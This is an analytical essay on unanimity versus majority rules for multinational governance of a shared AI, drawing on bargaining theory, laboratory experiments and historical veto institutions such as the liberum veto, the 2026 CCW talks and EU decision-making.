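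Public promises, like private information, can cause delay. A minister who has promised voters at least 40 per cent of the benefits may find it hard to accept 30, even if everyone knows that 30 would be worth having. If all three parties make such promises, their demands add up to 120 per cent and no division can satisfy them all. Making such a promise is riskier under simple majority, because the other two parties could reach a deal that leaves out the one that made it.

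### Why larger groups fail more often

Mailath and Postlewaite (1990), in *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents*, studied a yes-or-no decision that needs everyone's agreement, where each party privately knows what the decision is worth to it. They proved that, under very mild conditions and with independent valuations, the probability that a worthwhile decision passes falls to zero as the group grows. This holds for every bargaining procedure that lets every party refuse.

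Suppose an update would earn 6 per operator in licence fees, which the group can share out as it likes. Adapting to it costs each operator either 0 or 8, with equal probability, and nobody can check which. The average cost is 4, so the update is usually worth making.

An operator whose cost is 8 will sign only if it gets 8. An operator whose cost is 0 would also like to claim a cost of 8, and only the risk of making the update unaffordable deters it. The amount the group must pay operators to report their costs honestly therefore depends on how large that risk is.

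With two operators, the update earns 12, enough to cover one claim of 8 but not two. Lying is a large risk for an operator because it halves the chance that the update passes, so a payment of 4 is enough to keep the operator honest. The group never has to pay out more than 8 + 4 = 12, which the update's earnings cover.

With nine operators, the update earns 54, enough to cover six claims of 8. An operator that falsely claims 8 lowers the chance of passage only from 96 to 86 per cent, so it must be paid about 7.1 to stay honest. Even if no operator has a high cost, nine such payments come to 64, more than the update earns. The group then has to turn down some worthwhile updates, which makes claiming a high cost riskier and reduces the payment needed to keep each operator honest. The last column gives the best result any voluntary procedure can achieve.

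| Operators | Chance that the update is worth making | Highest chance that a worthwhile update exists and passes |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 75% |
| 3 | 88% | 71% |
| 5 | 81% | 64% |
| 9 | 91% | 53% |
| 50 | over 99.9% | 10% |

Neeman (1999), in *Property Rights and Efficiency of Voluntary Bargaining under Asymmetric Information*, gives the general intuition. As the group grows, each member risks less by misreporting but still gives up as much by telling the truth, so eventually everyone prefers to misreport. A party with a veto has so little influence on the outcome because it doesn't want to block the deal, only to be paid as if it might, and in a large group one more such claim rarely prevents agreement.

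When an operator says an update would impose high costs on it, the others can't tell whether it is bluffing, and paying every operator that might be bluffing can cost more than the update is worth. This undermines Buchanan and Tullock's expectation that rational parties eventually reach agreement.

A lower threshold removes the problem but can leave some operators worse off. If five of nine votes were enough, the group could promise 8 to each of five operators, for a total of 40, and always secure the votes it needed. The remaining 14 would give the other four 3.50 each, so any of them with a cost of 8 would lose 4.50. The update would also pass in the 9 per cent of cases where it isn't worth making.

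Contributions run into the same difficulty as compensation. *Lexicographic Robustness and the Efficiency of Optimal Mechanisms* (Kambhampati, 2026) considers a producer of a shared good that each party values at either 1 or 0 and that costs half a unit per party. If eight of nine parties value it, no single party's answer affects whether it is worth producing, so each of the eight can say 0 and pay nothing. The producer can collect money only by sometimes refusing to produce a good that is worth its cost. For a profit-seeking producer that gives priority to the cases in which it earns least, Kambhampati's formula gives a 50 per cent chance of production when eight of nine parties value the good, and 22 per cent when seven do. When ninety of a hundred parties value it, the chance is below 0.1 per cent.

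These results have exceptions. If the update in the example earned 8 or more per operator, the group could compensate every operator for the highest possible cost, and the update would always pass. An update with a very large gain and modest worst-case costs, like many security fixes, may therefore pass under unanimity. But a large enough total gain doesn't guarantee agreement, even when everyone knows about it, because the parties may still not know who bears the cost. Mailath and Postlewaite construct a case in which everyone knows that an update is worthwhile overall and the probability of agreement still goes to zero.

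Neeman proposes changing what each party has a right to refuse. In his example, a factory pollutes a town. If residents can forbid all production, they exaggerate the harm to get more compensation. If the factory may produce as much as it likes, they understate the harm to avoid paying it to stop. If the factory may produce up to a fixed level and needs consent beyond it, these incentives counteract each other. Neeman shows that a well-chosen level can make efficient voluntary agreement possible, although in some cases a little coercion is still needed. The operators could likewise let the AI disconnect up to a set amount of equipment without further approval and give everyone a veto over anything more.

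### Land assembly

Property developers face the same difficulty when they need every plot on a site. For example, a developer might need twenty adjoining plots, each equally likely to be worth 50 or 150 to its owner. Together the plots are worth 2,000 to their owners on average, and the finished site would be worth 2,500. Only an offer of 150 to every owner is sure to succeed, but that would cost 3,000, more than the finished site would be worth. Kominers and Weyl (2010) conclude more generally in *Concordance among Holdouts* that a buyer who can't coerce anyone must pay each owner close to the highest value that any owner could have.

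The nineteenth-century economist Antoine-Augustin Cournot studied goods assembled from parts that different monopolists sell, and his reasoning applies directly to an AI built from separately owned modules. If a customer's value for the whole system is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, a single owner would do best to charge 50 and would sell half the time, for an average income of 25. If nine owners each set a price for their own module, each will charge 10. The total is then 90, the system sells only 10 per cent of the time, and the nine earn an average of 9 between them. Each owner ignores the sales that the others lose when it raises its price, so holding out wastes most of the gain and leaves all nine poorer than they would be with a joint price.

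Kominers and Weyl suggest fixing each owner's share of the price in advance and letting an owner block a sale only by paying for the harm this does to the others. For example, a developer offers 100 for five plots, with a preset share of 20 each. Four owners value their plots at 15, and the fifth reports a value of 50. The reported values total 110, more than the offer, so the sale doesn't go ahead. The other four each miss out on a gain of 5, so the fifth owner pays a tax of 20. If its plot really is worth 50 to it, it is left with the equivalent of 30, which is better than selling for 20. If the plot is worth only 15 to it, it has paid 20 to keep something worth 15. Bluffing can't get it a better price either, because its share of any sale is fixed.

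The scheme doesn't fully protect every owner. If the fifth owner's plot were worth 30, the total would be 90 and the sale would go ahead, leaving that owner 10 worse off. Kominers and Weyl accept such losses so that more worthwhile sales can be completed. How much protection an owner gets depends on how closely the preset shares match the real values. Market prices offer a starting point for estimating the value of land, but nobody has comparable figures for what a new set of weights is worth to each electricity grid.

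### Sovereign debt

When a state can't pay its debts in full, its creditors may all be better off accepting less. Suppose a state owes 1 to each of a hundred bondholders. It can afford to pay 60 in total if they agree to a reduction, but if it defaults they will recover only 30 in total. It offers each of them 0.55.

If the bonds require every holder's consent to new terms, a holder who refuses keeps a claim to the full 1. If at most eleven refuse, the state can afford to pay them in full and the others 0.55. Each holder would like to be one of the eleven. If more than eleven refuse, the restructuring collapses and everyone gets 0.30.

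Collective action clauses replace this individual consent with a vote in which a qualified majority binds all bondholders. If the threshold is 75 per cent and the vote succeeds, a holder gets 0.55 whether it voted yes or no. Because the holder no longer gains anything by refusing, it can compare 0.55 with 0.30 and vote yes.

An investor could still buy 26 of the hundred bonds and block the vote. This would cost far more than holding out with a single bond, and the investor would lose on all 26 if the state defaulted. Because all holders must be treated equally, the investor also couldn't get a private payment. It could only push for a better offer to all hundred holders, and in this case the state could offer no more than 0.60. *Bargaining collectively* (Bond and Eraslan, 2005) studies negotiations in which every proposal must treat all members of the group alike and the vote binds everyone,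 and gives the restructuring of a company's bonds as an example.

Equal terms also protect the minority, which gets nothing in the Baron-Ferejohn model. If every division had to be equal, each of the nine operators would get a ninth of the gain even under a six-of-nine rule, and no single operator could hold out for more. This would work well for licence income or computing time. But while a bondholder cares only about the amount it gets back, the same update can affect each operator's grid differently, so equal terms would do little for an operator whose grid the update puts at risk.

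### Which of these conditions a shared AI would meet

A shared AI would most clearly meet the condition of private information, since operators have good reason to keep their grids' weaknesses secret. The results for large groups are less worrying because most proposed arrangements involve nine or ten governments, not fifty, although the table above shows substantial losses at nine. Operators that use similar equipment will have similar costs, which makes false claims easier to spot and violates the assumption that valuations are independent.

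Differences in bargaining strength seem hard to avoid. The party that trains the weights can probably write better updates than its partners, and a country able to build its own AI has a better outside option than one that can't. Some parties might gain from a deadlock if their partners' chips lock down while their own keep running. All of these would be advantages under unanimity, but they depend little on how badly an update might hurt the party that vetoes it.

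Most of these models cover a single decision, but the governors of a shared AI would vote on many updates. Repetition could make matters worse, because a party that once accepts little in return for its consent may get low offers afterwards. But it also allows remedies that a single sale of land does not. In the nine-operator example, the group could let each operator claim high costs on only half of all updates, so that an operator would have to save its claims for the updates that hurt it most. The group could also introduce a large change in stages. Buchanan and Tullock point out that parties have less reason to bargain hard when there is less left to gain, so an operator asked to approve a permission for one substation at a time has less to hold out for at each step. But it would also have more chances to hold out, so whether staging reduces the total effort of bargaining depends on how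 much work each round takes.

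## What laboratory experiments show about vetoes and delay

Economists have tested the prediction that vetoes cause no delay under full information by paying students to divide sums of money.

### Three people and £20

Miller and Vanberg ran the most direct test, in Oxford, with 48 students in groups of three. Each group had £20 to divide, and the sum shrank by 10 per cent whenever a proposal failed. A proposal needed two votes out of three to pass in half the sessions and all three in the other half. The students played fifteen games, each in a new anonymous group, and could not talk to each other.

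In the first round, 87 per cent of proposals passed under majority rule and 70 per cent under unanimity. Part of this gap exists because three people agree less often than two, but the students also voted differently under the two rules. In theory, a player should accept about 30 per cent of the money, yet students turned down offers at that level 48 per cent of the time under majority rule and 64 per cent under unanimity. Under both rules, about 90 per cent accepted anything above 31 per cent.

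Miller and Vanberg's explanation is that a player who says no under majority rule may be left out of the next proposal, while under unanimity nobody can be left out. In the 22 cases under unanimity where they could compare a refused offer with the next one, the refused offer averaged 28 per cent of £20, or £5.60, and the next averaged 32 per cent of the remaining £18, or £5.76. Holding out therefore gained the player an average of 16 pence and cost the group £2, though 22 cases are too few to show whether it usually pays.

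The veto protected players from being left with nothing. Under majority rule, one proposal in five gave somebody nothing in the first game, and more than three-quarters did in the last ten games, as students learned to leave someone out. Under unanimity, almost every proposal gave each player at least 30 per cent.

### Groups of three and seven

Buchanan and Tullock expected unanimous agreement to be especially hard to reach in large groups. Miller and Vanberg tested this in *Group size and decision rules in legislative bargaining* (2014). They had 101 Oxford students divide £20 in groups of three or £50 in groups of seven. Half the money disappeared after each failed round.

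The table compares the two experiments. The last two columns are estimates of how much of the money a group loses on average, assuming that later proposals fail as often as first ones.

| Group size and cost of a failed round | Passed, majority | Passed, unanimity | Money lost, majority | Money lost, unanimity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 players, 10% | 87% | 70% | 1.5% | 4% |
| 3 players, 50% | 88% | 74% | 6% | 15% |
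| 7 players, 50% | 75% | 67% | 14% | 20% |

Unanimity reduced the passage rate by 14 points in groups of three and by 8 points in groups of seven. The reduction did not grow with group size, though the difference between the two group sizes could be due to chance.

The nine-party example at the start assumed that each additional approval required doubles the loss incurred in reaching agreement. In groups of three, unanimity needs one more vote than majority rule and the loss is two to three times as large, so doubling looks about right. In groups of seven, unanimity needs three more votes, so doubling would make the loss eight times as large, but it is only about 1.4 times as large. If nine governments behaved like these groups of seven, the loss from requiring unanimity would be much smaller than the example suggests.

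The follow-up also weakens the evidence that people hold out under unanimity. When Miller and Vanberg compared similar offers, they found that students rejected them more often under unanimity only when the offers were low and the group had three members. In groups of seven, 75 per cent of students offered something below an equal share accepted it under unanimity, compared with 51 per cent under majority rule.

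According to the paper, large groups failed more often because unanimity required more votes, many students refused less than an equal share, and proposers asked for more. Under unanimity, the average proposer asked for 1.07 times an equal share in groups of three and 1.28 times in groups of seven.

Members of a group also tended to vote the same way. Under unanimity in groups of seven, 91 per cent of the votes on other people's proposals were in favour. If the six members other than the proposer had decided independently, all six would have approved 57 per cent of proposals, but 67 per cent passed. The earlier calculation for nine operators who each approve 90 per cent of updates probably overstates the number of blocked updates, because it assumes that the operators decide independently.

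### When only one player has a veto

Kagel, Sung and Winter (2010), in *Veto power in committees*, studied groups of three that decided by majority, except that one member could block any proposal. These groups took longer to decide and reached less consensus than groups without a veto holder.

According to *Legislative Bargaining Experiments* (2020), a survey of the field, most of the extra delay arose because members without a veto could not get their first proposals passed. The delay was worse when a failed round shrank the money by only 5 per cent than when it shrank it by half. Veto holders got larger shares when they made the proposal, but smaller than theory predicts. In a further test, having the veto was worth more than having the right to propose.

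Giving only one party a veto therefore doesn't remove the delay, and the other parties lose the protection of their own veto. This is bad for the smaller founders in Forethought's design, where the United States alone could block any major decision.

The outcome may be even worse over many decisions. In these experiments, a group broke up as soon as it agreed, but a shared AI's configuration stays in force until the parties replace it. Nunnari's model in *Dynamic Legislative Bargaining with Veto Power* predicts that when a division of money persists in this way, a single veto holder eventually gets almost everything, whatever the starting division. This takes longer if the members are patient or the veto holder has less control over proposals.

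### Letting the players talk

In Miller and Vanberg's experiment, students could bargain only by voting no. Miller and Vanberg expected that letting players state their demands first might cause further delay under unanimity. When other researchers let players talk freely, there was less delay under unanimity.

In *Communication in Bargaining Games with Unanimity* (Agranov and Tergiman, 2018), 155 students in Los Angeles bargained over money in groups of five under a unanimity rule, and a fifth of the money disappeared after each failed round. Without communication, 44 per cent of groups did not agree in the first round, and groups lost about 15 per cent of the money. When members could send each other messages before the proposal, fewer than 7 per cent of groups were delayed, and groups lost only 1 per cent. Most messages went to the whole group, many of them about fairness, and more than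 90 per cent of the agreements split the money exactly equally.

Under majority rule, members compete by privately telling the proposer how little they would accept. The proposer picks the partners who would accept the least and keeps more.

Conversation helps less when the players are in different positions. In an experiment reported in *Legislative bargaining with costly communication* (Merkel and Vanberg, 2020), each second of talk raised the chance that the game would end before anyone could make a proposal. If it did, each player received a fixed fallback payment, and these payments added up to less than the sum being divided. Requiring unanimity led to longer talks and more breakdowns when the fallback payments differed, but not when they were equal. One likely reason is that an equal split looks obviously fair when everyone is in the same position, while a player with a better fallback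 can argue for more.

In a 2025 experiment, Piazolo and Vanberg tested their model of hidden fallbacks. Under unanimity, participants did vote no to get better offers, and their groups reached agreement less often than groups under majority rule. Behaviour under majority rule only partly matched the theory.

The nine grid operators would have unequal and partly hidden fallbacks, so their talks would probably go less smoothly than those of five students with identical positions.

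### Groups that choose their own threshold

In the experiments so far, the researchers imposed the voting rule, but in *An experimental investigation of the calculus of consent*, Hoffer and Niederjohn (2025) let 17 groups of five choose how many votes, from one to five, a proposal needed to pass in each of nine rounds. The group then had to agree on a point on a grid, and each member had a different favourite point.

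Members lost money for every unit of distance between their favourite point and the group's choice, which represented external cost. The group also paid a fee for each vote that the proposer collected, which represented decision cost. Members chose a threshold after learning both prices but before learning where their favourite points would be, which is roughly the position that Buchanan and Tullock imagined. The table shows the average threshold that members voted for.

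| Loss per unit of distance | Fee of $0.50 per vote | Fee of $1 per vote | Fee of $2 per vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.10 | 2.78 | 2.49 | 2.18 |
| $0.25 | 3.06 | 2.53 | 2.16 |
| $0.50 | 3.66 | 2.66 | 2.31 |

The thresholds mostly moved as Buchanan and Tullock would predict. Members wanted to require more votes when a bad decision would do more harm, and fewer when votes were expensive. But when a vote cost $2, a fivefold increase in potential harm raised the average threshold by only 0.13.

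No group chose unanimity. This is weaker evidence against unanimity than it may seem, because Hoffer and Niederjohn set the price of each additional vote. Their experiment shows how people respond to a known decision cost, but not how large that cost would be in a real negotiation.

Hoffer and Niederjohn also report that groups with lower thresholds earned more, but their earnings figures are hard to rely on. In one round, they give an average group profit of $318 for a one-vote rule, although the five members started with $30 each, or $150 in total, and could only lose money from there.

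An experiment by Walker and colleagues (2000), summarised in later work, let groups choose between simple majority and unanimity. When members' preferences were symmetric, groups that chose unanimity came closer to the highest possible total payoff.

### When waiting pays

In most of these games, waiting could only lose the players money. With an AI, waiting can also help, because engineers may have a better version ready in a few months. Eraslan and Merlo showed in 2002 that when waiting can help, a majority may settle too early, while parties that all have a veto wait for as long as it benefits the group.

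Agranov, Eraslan and Tergiman (2023), in *Bargaining in the Shadow of Uncertainty*, tested this with 288 students in San Diego. Groups of three started with $24 to divide and could talk freely. If they didn't agree, there was a 20 per cent chance that the game ended and everyone got nothing. Otherwise, the budget in the next round was equally likely to be $24 or a larger amount, which was $48 in some sessions and $96 in others.

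In the sessions with a possible $48, a group that always waits for the larger budget gets $32 on average, so the group as a whole should turn down $24. But under majority rule, the proposer can offer one partner $9.60, keep $14.40 and give the third member nothing. The game might end or the partner might be left out later, so the partner can expect only $9.60 from continuing and accepts. Under unanimity, the proposer would have to pay both of the others and would keep at most $4.80, and so prefers to wait.

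With a possible $96, waiting is worth $64 to the group, enough that theory predicts waiting under both rules.

The next table shows the results. The earnings are calculated from the frequencies that Agranov and colleagues report. The last column shows what groups would have earned with average luck, if they had delayed just as often and exactly a fifth of games had ended after each failed round.

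| Larger budget and rule | Small budget not settled | Games ending with nothing | Average group earnings | Earnings with average luck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $48, majority | 54% | 15% | $27 | $27 |
| $48, unanimity | 80% | 30% | $26 | $29 |
| $96, majority | 73% | 22% | $47 | $48 |
| $96, unanimity | 95% | 34% | $56 | $60 |

Groups with vetoes waited more often in both cases. When the larger budget was $48, waiting didn't earn them more money, because an unusually large number of their games ended by chance. With average luck, they would have earned about 6 per cent more than the majority groups. When the larger budget was $96, the advantage was about 25 per cent.

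Much of the difference came from individual vetoes. In the $48 sessions, proposers made no offer on the small budget about half the time under either rule. When they did make one, majority groups rejected it 7 per cent of the time and unanimity groups 58 per cent. A single vote decided nearly half of the rejections under unanimity.

These members had objections besides unfair shares. Under unanimity, 43 per cent of proposals to split the small budget equally failed, compared with 4 per cent under majority rule. When the budget was fixed at $24, almost all equal splits passed under both rules.

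Majority groups were also more patient than theory predicts. With a possible $48, they were predicted never to wait, but they waited more than half the time. Agranov and colleagues think this is because many groups split the money equally among all three members, which reduced the risk of being left out after waiting.

The same researchers confirmed that vetoes are harmful when groups have nothing to gain by waiting. When the amount to be divided was fixed at $24, groups rejected 26 per cent of proposals under unanimity and 8 per cent under majority rule, even though they could talk. That is much more disagreement than Agranov and Tergiman found in their groups of five, so talking doesn't reliably solve the problem.

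Whether a veto helps therefore depends partly on the update. If five grid operators would benefit immediately from a half-tested update that lets the AI disconnect equipment, they might pass it even though a safer version for all nine was a few months away. A veto would let the other four insist on waiting. A fix for a known security hole is more like the shrinking £20, because waiting has no benefit.

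### From £20 to a shared AI

The students in Miller and Vanberg's first experiment took home about £10 each. With so little money at stake, someone can afford to turn down an offer out of irritation. A government with much more at stake might be more careful, but it would also have more to gain from holding out, so it is hard to say how larger stakes would change the results.

Across Miller and Vanberg's two experiments, groups of three agreed about as often when a failed round cost 50 per cent of the money as when it cost 10 per cent. This suggests that urgency alone may not get a security fix approved quickly. The evidence is mixed, though, because Kagel and colleagues found less delay when it was more expensive.

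Students also decide only for themselves, while a delegate has to defend the result to a minister and may have lawyers, technical advisers and months to negotiate. The experimenters usually reshuffled the groups after every game, so players couldn't build a reputation. The governors of an AI would know each other for years, so they could return favours but could also become known for being difficult.

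Dividing a fixed sum is probably the most important simplification. Everyone knows what the money is worth and can easily find an equal split, but neither is true of a new set of weights. Since unanimity did worse when fallbacks were unequal or hidden, the simplest experiments probably understate how much vetoes would delay such an update.

Being able to pay each other might help people agree sooner. The survey describes an experiment by Christiansen and colleagues (2014) in which groups of three people who wanted different policies decided by majority. When they also had money to divide, first proposals were much more likely to pass and the groups were generally better off.

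When players fail to agree in these games, the money also shrinks for all of them. In a shared AI, one operator may like the current configuration and lose nothing when talks fail. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about permanent gridlock, especially since only 13 per cent of groups in Miller and Vanberg's first experiment needed a second round.

Finally, no player could end up with less than nothing from the bargaining, so the worst a majority could do was leave someone out. Most of these experiments measure part of the decision cost of a veto, but they don't include the severe harm that would be the main reason to want one.

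## How institutions with universal vetoes have fared

Governments have run joint bodies under universal vetoes for centuries, and some of these bodies have been deadlocked for years.

### The American Confederation

Under the Articles of Confederation, the first constitution of the United States, Congress could borrow money, make treaties or go to war if nine of the thirteen states agreed. Changing the Articles took the consent of Congress and all thirteen state legislatures.

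Congress had war debts and no power to tax, so in 1781 it asked the states to let it collect a 5 per cent duty on imports. Rhode Island refused in 1782, and Virginia then withdrew its consent. Congress tried again in 1783 with a duty limited to 25 years. By 1786 New York was the only holdout, because it would agree only on conditions that Congress could not accept.

Both states had busy ports and earned money from their own import duties, some of it from customers in neighbouring states. A federal duty threatened that income, so neither state was simply a holdout. Wicksell would have told the other states to compensate them, but Congress had little to pay with because the vetoes had denied it a revenue.

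Maryland gained more by withholding its signature. It refused to ratify the Articles of Confederation until 1781, after Virginia had offered to give up its western land claims.

The convention of 1787 ignored the rule that every state had to approve amendments to the Articles of Confederation. The new Constitution would take effect once nine states had ratified it, and only among the states that ratified. In *Federalist No. 40*, James Madison conceded that this departed from the Articles, but called it absurd to let one state, with about a sixtieth of the country's people, decide the fate of the other twelve. The new government started work in 1789 with eleven states. Rhode Island joined in 1790 by a margin of two votes, after the Senate had passed a bill to cut off trade with it.

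The new Constitution lowered the threshold for amendments to three-quarters of the states, which then meant ten of thirteen. Each state kept a veto only over the loss of its equal vote in the Senate, the change that small states feared most.

Because amending the Articles of Confederation required unanimity, their text did not change for six years, until most of the states replaced them entirely. The states could do this because each kept its land, people and taxes when it left. Grid operators could leave a shared AI in the same way only if they could copy its weights or afford to build another system.

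### Poland and the price of one vote

In the Polish–Lithuanian Commonwealth, any deputy could end a session of parliament and cancel everything it had passed. Nobles defended this *liberum veto* as protection against the king and corrupt majorities. A deputy first used it to break up a session in 1652. Of about 150 sessions between 1573 and 1763, roughly a third passed no laws, and in the thirty-year reign of Augustus III only one session passed any.

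Foreign governments could stop a reform in Poland by paying a single deputy to veto it. Russia, Prussia and France all bought votes, and in 1720 Russia and Prussia agreed to protect the Polish constitution, including the veto, because it kept their neighbour weak.

Outsiders who wanted a vote to fail bribed deputies to block it. Unlike ordinary holdouts, these deputies might not have changed their votes for a better offer from the other deputies. Outsiders could also bribe someone who has a veto over a shared AI. For example, someone who wanted to keep a security hole open in the grid operators' system would need only one operator to refuse the fix.

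Suppose each of nine operators has a 1 per cent chance of giving in to outside pressure, independently of the others. Under unanimity, the chance that an outsider can block a fix is about 9 per cent. If six votes are enough to pass it, the outsider needs four operators to refuse, and the chance falls to about one in 800,000. A powerful state might put pressure on several operators at once, which would make the second figure much too low, but it would still have to win over four of them. In a parliament of 200 deputies, each with the same 1 per cent chance of giving in, the outsider would succeed 87 per cent of the time under unanimity.

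The Poles also escaped the veto by using a body with a different rule, since a parliament that declared itself a "confederation" could decide by majority. One of these abolished the veto in the constitution of 3 May 1791. Russia invaded the following year, and by 1795 the neighbouring powers had divided up the whole country. It is hard to say how much of this to blame on the veto, because a few great landowners controlled many of the deputies and could have resisted a stronger state by other means, and the neighbours had much larger armies.

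### The weapons conference of November 2026

The 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons add a separate protocol for each kind of weapon. They decide by consensus, so any party can block a decision. They met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026 to decide whether to negotiate a protocol on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human operator.

The table shows the competing plans for the treaty's expert group, followed by the final decision. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reported them from the UN conference documents in *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026).

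| Plan | What the group would write | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | A non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| Seven countries | A new protocol | Draft for the 2027 meeting | 25 in 2027 |
| Compromise in a conference document | A new protocol | Draft for the 2028 meeting | 15 a year |
| Adopted | An "instrument" of undecided legal status | Report to the 2028 meeting | 10 a year |

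The seven countries were Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama, according to the Associated Press report *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (ABC News, 2026). The United States argued that governments could revise a non-binding document as the technology changed and apply it without waiting for ratification. It also said nobody had shown a need for new legal limits.

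Russia objected to the agenda on the first day. *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026), drawing on Politico and NPR, reports that Russia also kept out observers, including the European Union, and that the other delegations had to continue informally. The conference never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure. The UN's final document records this without naming the countries responsible, so the accounts of who objected come from journalists, diplomats and campaigners.

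The most detailed account of the talks is Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), published by Lex International, a group that wants a treaty. By Thursday evening the draft included "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument" as an alternative to "protocol". At about two on Saturday morning the text still proposed to negotiate an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly rejected both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three both had been removed, and the group's task was to "elaborate" an instrument by consensus.

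A Brazilian diplomat told Politico that supporters of a treaty gave way because they feared leaving with nothing. The expert group's mandate ran out in 2026, so without a deal it would have had no task. This resembles the earlier example of five parties setting a level of caution, in which the party most content with the status quo decides how far the others can move.

Support would probably have been sufficient under a simple-majority rule, but might not have been under a two-thirds rule. On 29 October a committee of the UN General Assembly, which decides by majority, voted 163 to 5, with nine abstentions, to urge the treaty's members to start negotiating. The United States, Russia, North Korea, Israel and Belarus voted against. Two EU diplomats told Politico that Britain, South Korea, Japan and Turkey, none of which had voted against, also resisted binding rules in Geneva. Stop Killer Robots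 (2026), a campaign for a treaty, had counted 66 of the 128 members as ready to negotiate by August, just over half and 20 short of two-thirds. Løvold reports that at the conference itself a clear majority backed a protocol by 2028.

The usual defence of a veto, that it protects a country from being bound against its will, fits this case badly because a protocol binds only the countries that join it. Russia could have let the others write one and stayed out. Instead, its veto stopped them from making a rule for themselves under this treaty. Russia might still have feared that a ban would turn opinion against weapons it wants to use.

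The supporters had their own reason to want Russia included. 日本時事新聞 points out that a protocol without the United States, Russia and China would restrict Japan while leaving its neighbours free. Countries that wanted to ban landmines and cluster munitions accepted that drawback and left the consensus forums to write separate treaties in 1997 and 2008. None of those three powers has joined either treaty. Løvold expects supporters of rules on autonomous weapons to move to another forum as well.

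The consensus process was slow, but it did not stop completely. The expert group's previous mandate was to list "elements" of an instrument. It adopted that list by consensus on 4 September, its chair told a preparatory meeting, according to a UN transcript. The list describes the weapons in question and states that responsibility for their use cannot pass to a machine. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement", while conceding that others might see the glass as half empty. The group now has to write the instrument itself.

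The consensus rule also caused problems before members began discussing substantive issues. Their 2025 annual meeting was cut from three days to one and lasted 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5*. Its president had been nominated on the understanding that the meeting would be short. A consortium can avoid most of this by letting a simple majority set agendas and choose chairs, whatever threshold it uses for updates.

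### Climate talks without a voting rule

The COP31 climate conference in Antalya overlapped with the meeting in Geneva and also worked by consensus, though its members never chose that rule. Tahir (2026) explains in *How consensus became a veto on climate action* that the draft rules for the first conference in 1995 allowed a two-thirds vote as a last resort. Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and other oil exporters objected, and the members have never settled the dispute. The rules therefore remain a draft, and the members have no agreed way to vote on matters of substance.

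Buchanan and Tullock had to assume that the parties would choose a voting rule unanimously. If the parties start work before choosing one, as they did in the climate talks, any party that likes having a veto can keep it by refusing to agree on a replacement. The operators of a shared AI should therefore set the voting thresholds in the founding agreement, while each still has a reason to compromise in order to get the system.

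Saudi Arabia and its allies defend consensus as a protection of sovereignty. They and other developing countries also fear that rich countries would use majority votes to weaken the principle that those who emitted most should do most. Joanna Depledge, a historian of the climate talks quoted by Tahir, considers the original blocking an act of sabotage. But she also says that Saudi Arabia probably couldn't keep obstructing if China and India completely opposed it, which suggests that one country's veto may depend on several others not objecting.

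### What vetoes have earned in the European Union

The European Union decides most laws by qualified majority but still requires unanimity for taxation, most foreign policy and the admission of new members. In recent years, Hungary's government has used the resulting veto more conspicuously than any other member's.

In 2022 Hungary agreed to an embargo on Russian oil only after the other EU members exempted oil that arrives by pipeline. That December it dropped its opposition to an €18 billion loan for Ukraine and to a minimum tax on large companies. In the same package, the other governments approved Hungary's €5.8 billion recovery plan and reduced the EU funds they were freezing over corruption concerns from €7.5 billion to €6.3 billion. In December 2023 the European Commission released about €10 billion to Hungary the day before a summit on Ukraine. At the summit, Prime Minister Viktor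 Orbán left the room so that the other leaders could agree to open membership talks with Ukraine, but he blocked €50 billion in aid until February 2024.

The pipeline exemption looks like the compensation Wicksell had in mind, since Hungary depended on that oil. The €10 billion is harder to interpret. The Commission said Hungary had earned it by reforming its courts, and the European Parliament challenged the decision in court. If the money did buy consent, it was unrelated to any harm that talks with Ukraine would cause Hungary. A party with vetoes over many subjects can use one of them to get paid on another, and the payment is then no evidence of whether the blocked measure was harmful.

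Other governments have looked for ways around the veto. The freeze on Russian central bank assets used to need a unanimous vote every six months, but in December 2025 they extended it indefinitely under an emergency clause that requires only a qualified majority. This is like grid operators reclassifying an update to their shared AI so that it needs fewer votes. The governments may well have been right to use the clause, but it shows that parties acting in good faith can also feel pressure to mislabel a decision.

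Proposals for more majority voting continue, and the treaties already allow leaders to switch many subjects to it if all of them agree. BiEPAG's *How to Overcome the Veto?*, from October 2026, covers membership talks, in which any government can stop a candidate at many intermediate stages. It would divide those stages into three groups:

- For the rule of law, foreign policy and disputes between neighbours, a decision would need 20 of the 27 countries, representing 65 per cent of the population. A government could still appeal to a vital national interest, which would send the matter to the national leaders to decide by consensus.
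- For farm subsidies, regional funds and the budget, the same majority would be enough, with no appeal.
- For technical checks of whether a candidate follows EU law, the Commission's recommendation would stand unless a qualified majority rejected it within 90 days.

Under the last of these rules, a single objector can no longer block a decision alone and has to find allies to stop it. For the nine operators, the equivalent would be a security fix that takes effect unless six of them vote against it. Such a rule only makes sense where somebody trustworthy makes the recommendation.

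BiEPAG's plan needs no treaty change, but the governments must approve it unanimously. To win over reluctant governments, it leaves them a version of the veto where they care most. That is a sensible offer to a government worried about its vital interests, but not to one that benefits from blocking technical stages over unrelated disputes.

### The long move away from unanimity

According to Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026), early international organisations required unanimity because governments thought that being outvoted violated their sovereignty. Technical unions began to use majority votes in the nineteenth century. Their tasks were narrow, so governments had less to fear, and the delegates were technical experts, who minded losing a vote less than diplomats did. The note is rough and based partly on conversations with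 language models, and its historical account stops around 1980.

Weighted voting spread to commodity organisations after the First World War and to the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund after the Second. In the post-war period, about 45 per cent of international organisations used majority voting, 35 per cent unanimity and 20 per cent weighted votes. Many used different rules for different decisions, and the strictest rules usually covered money, security or amendments.

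Amending the IMF's rules or changing its members' quotas requires 85 per cent of the votes, and only the United States has enough votes to block such changes alone. Forethought reports that this requirement is holding up a redistribution that would give China more votes and change the shares held by the United States and Europe.

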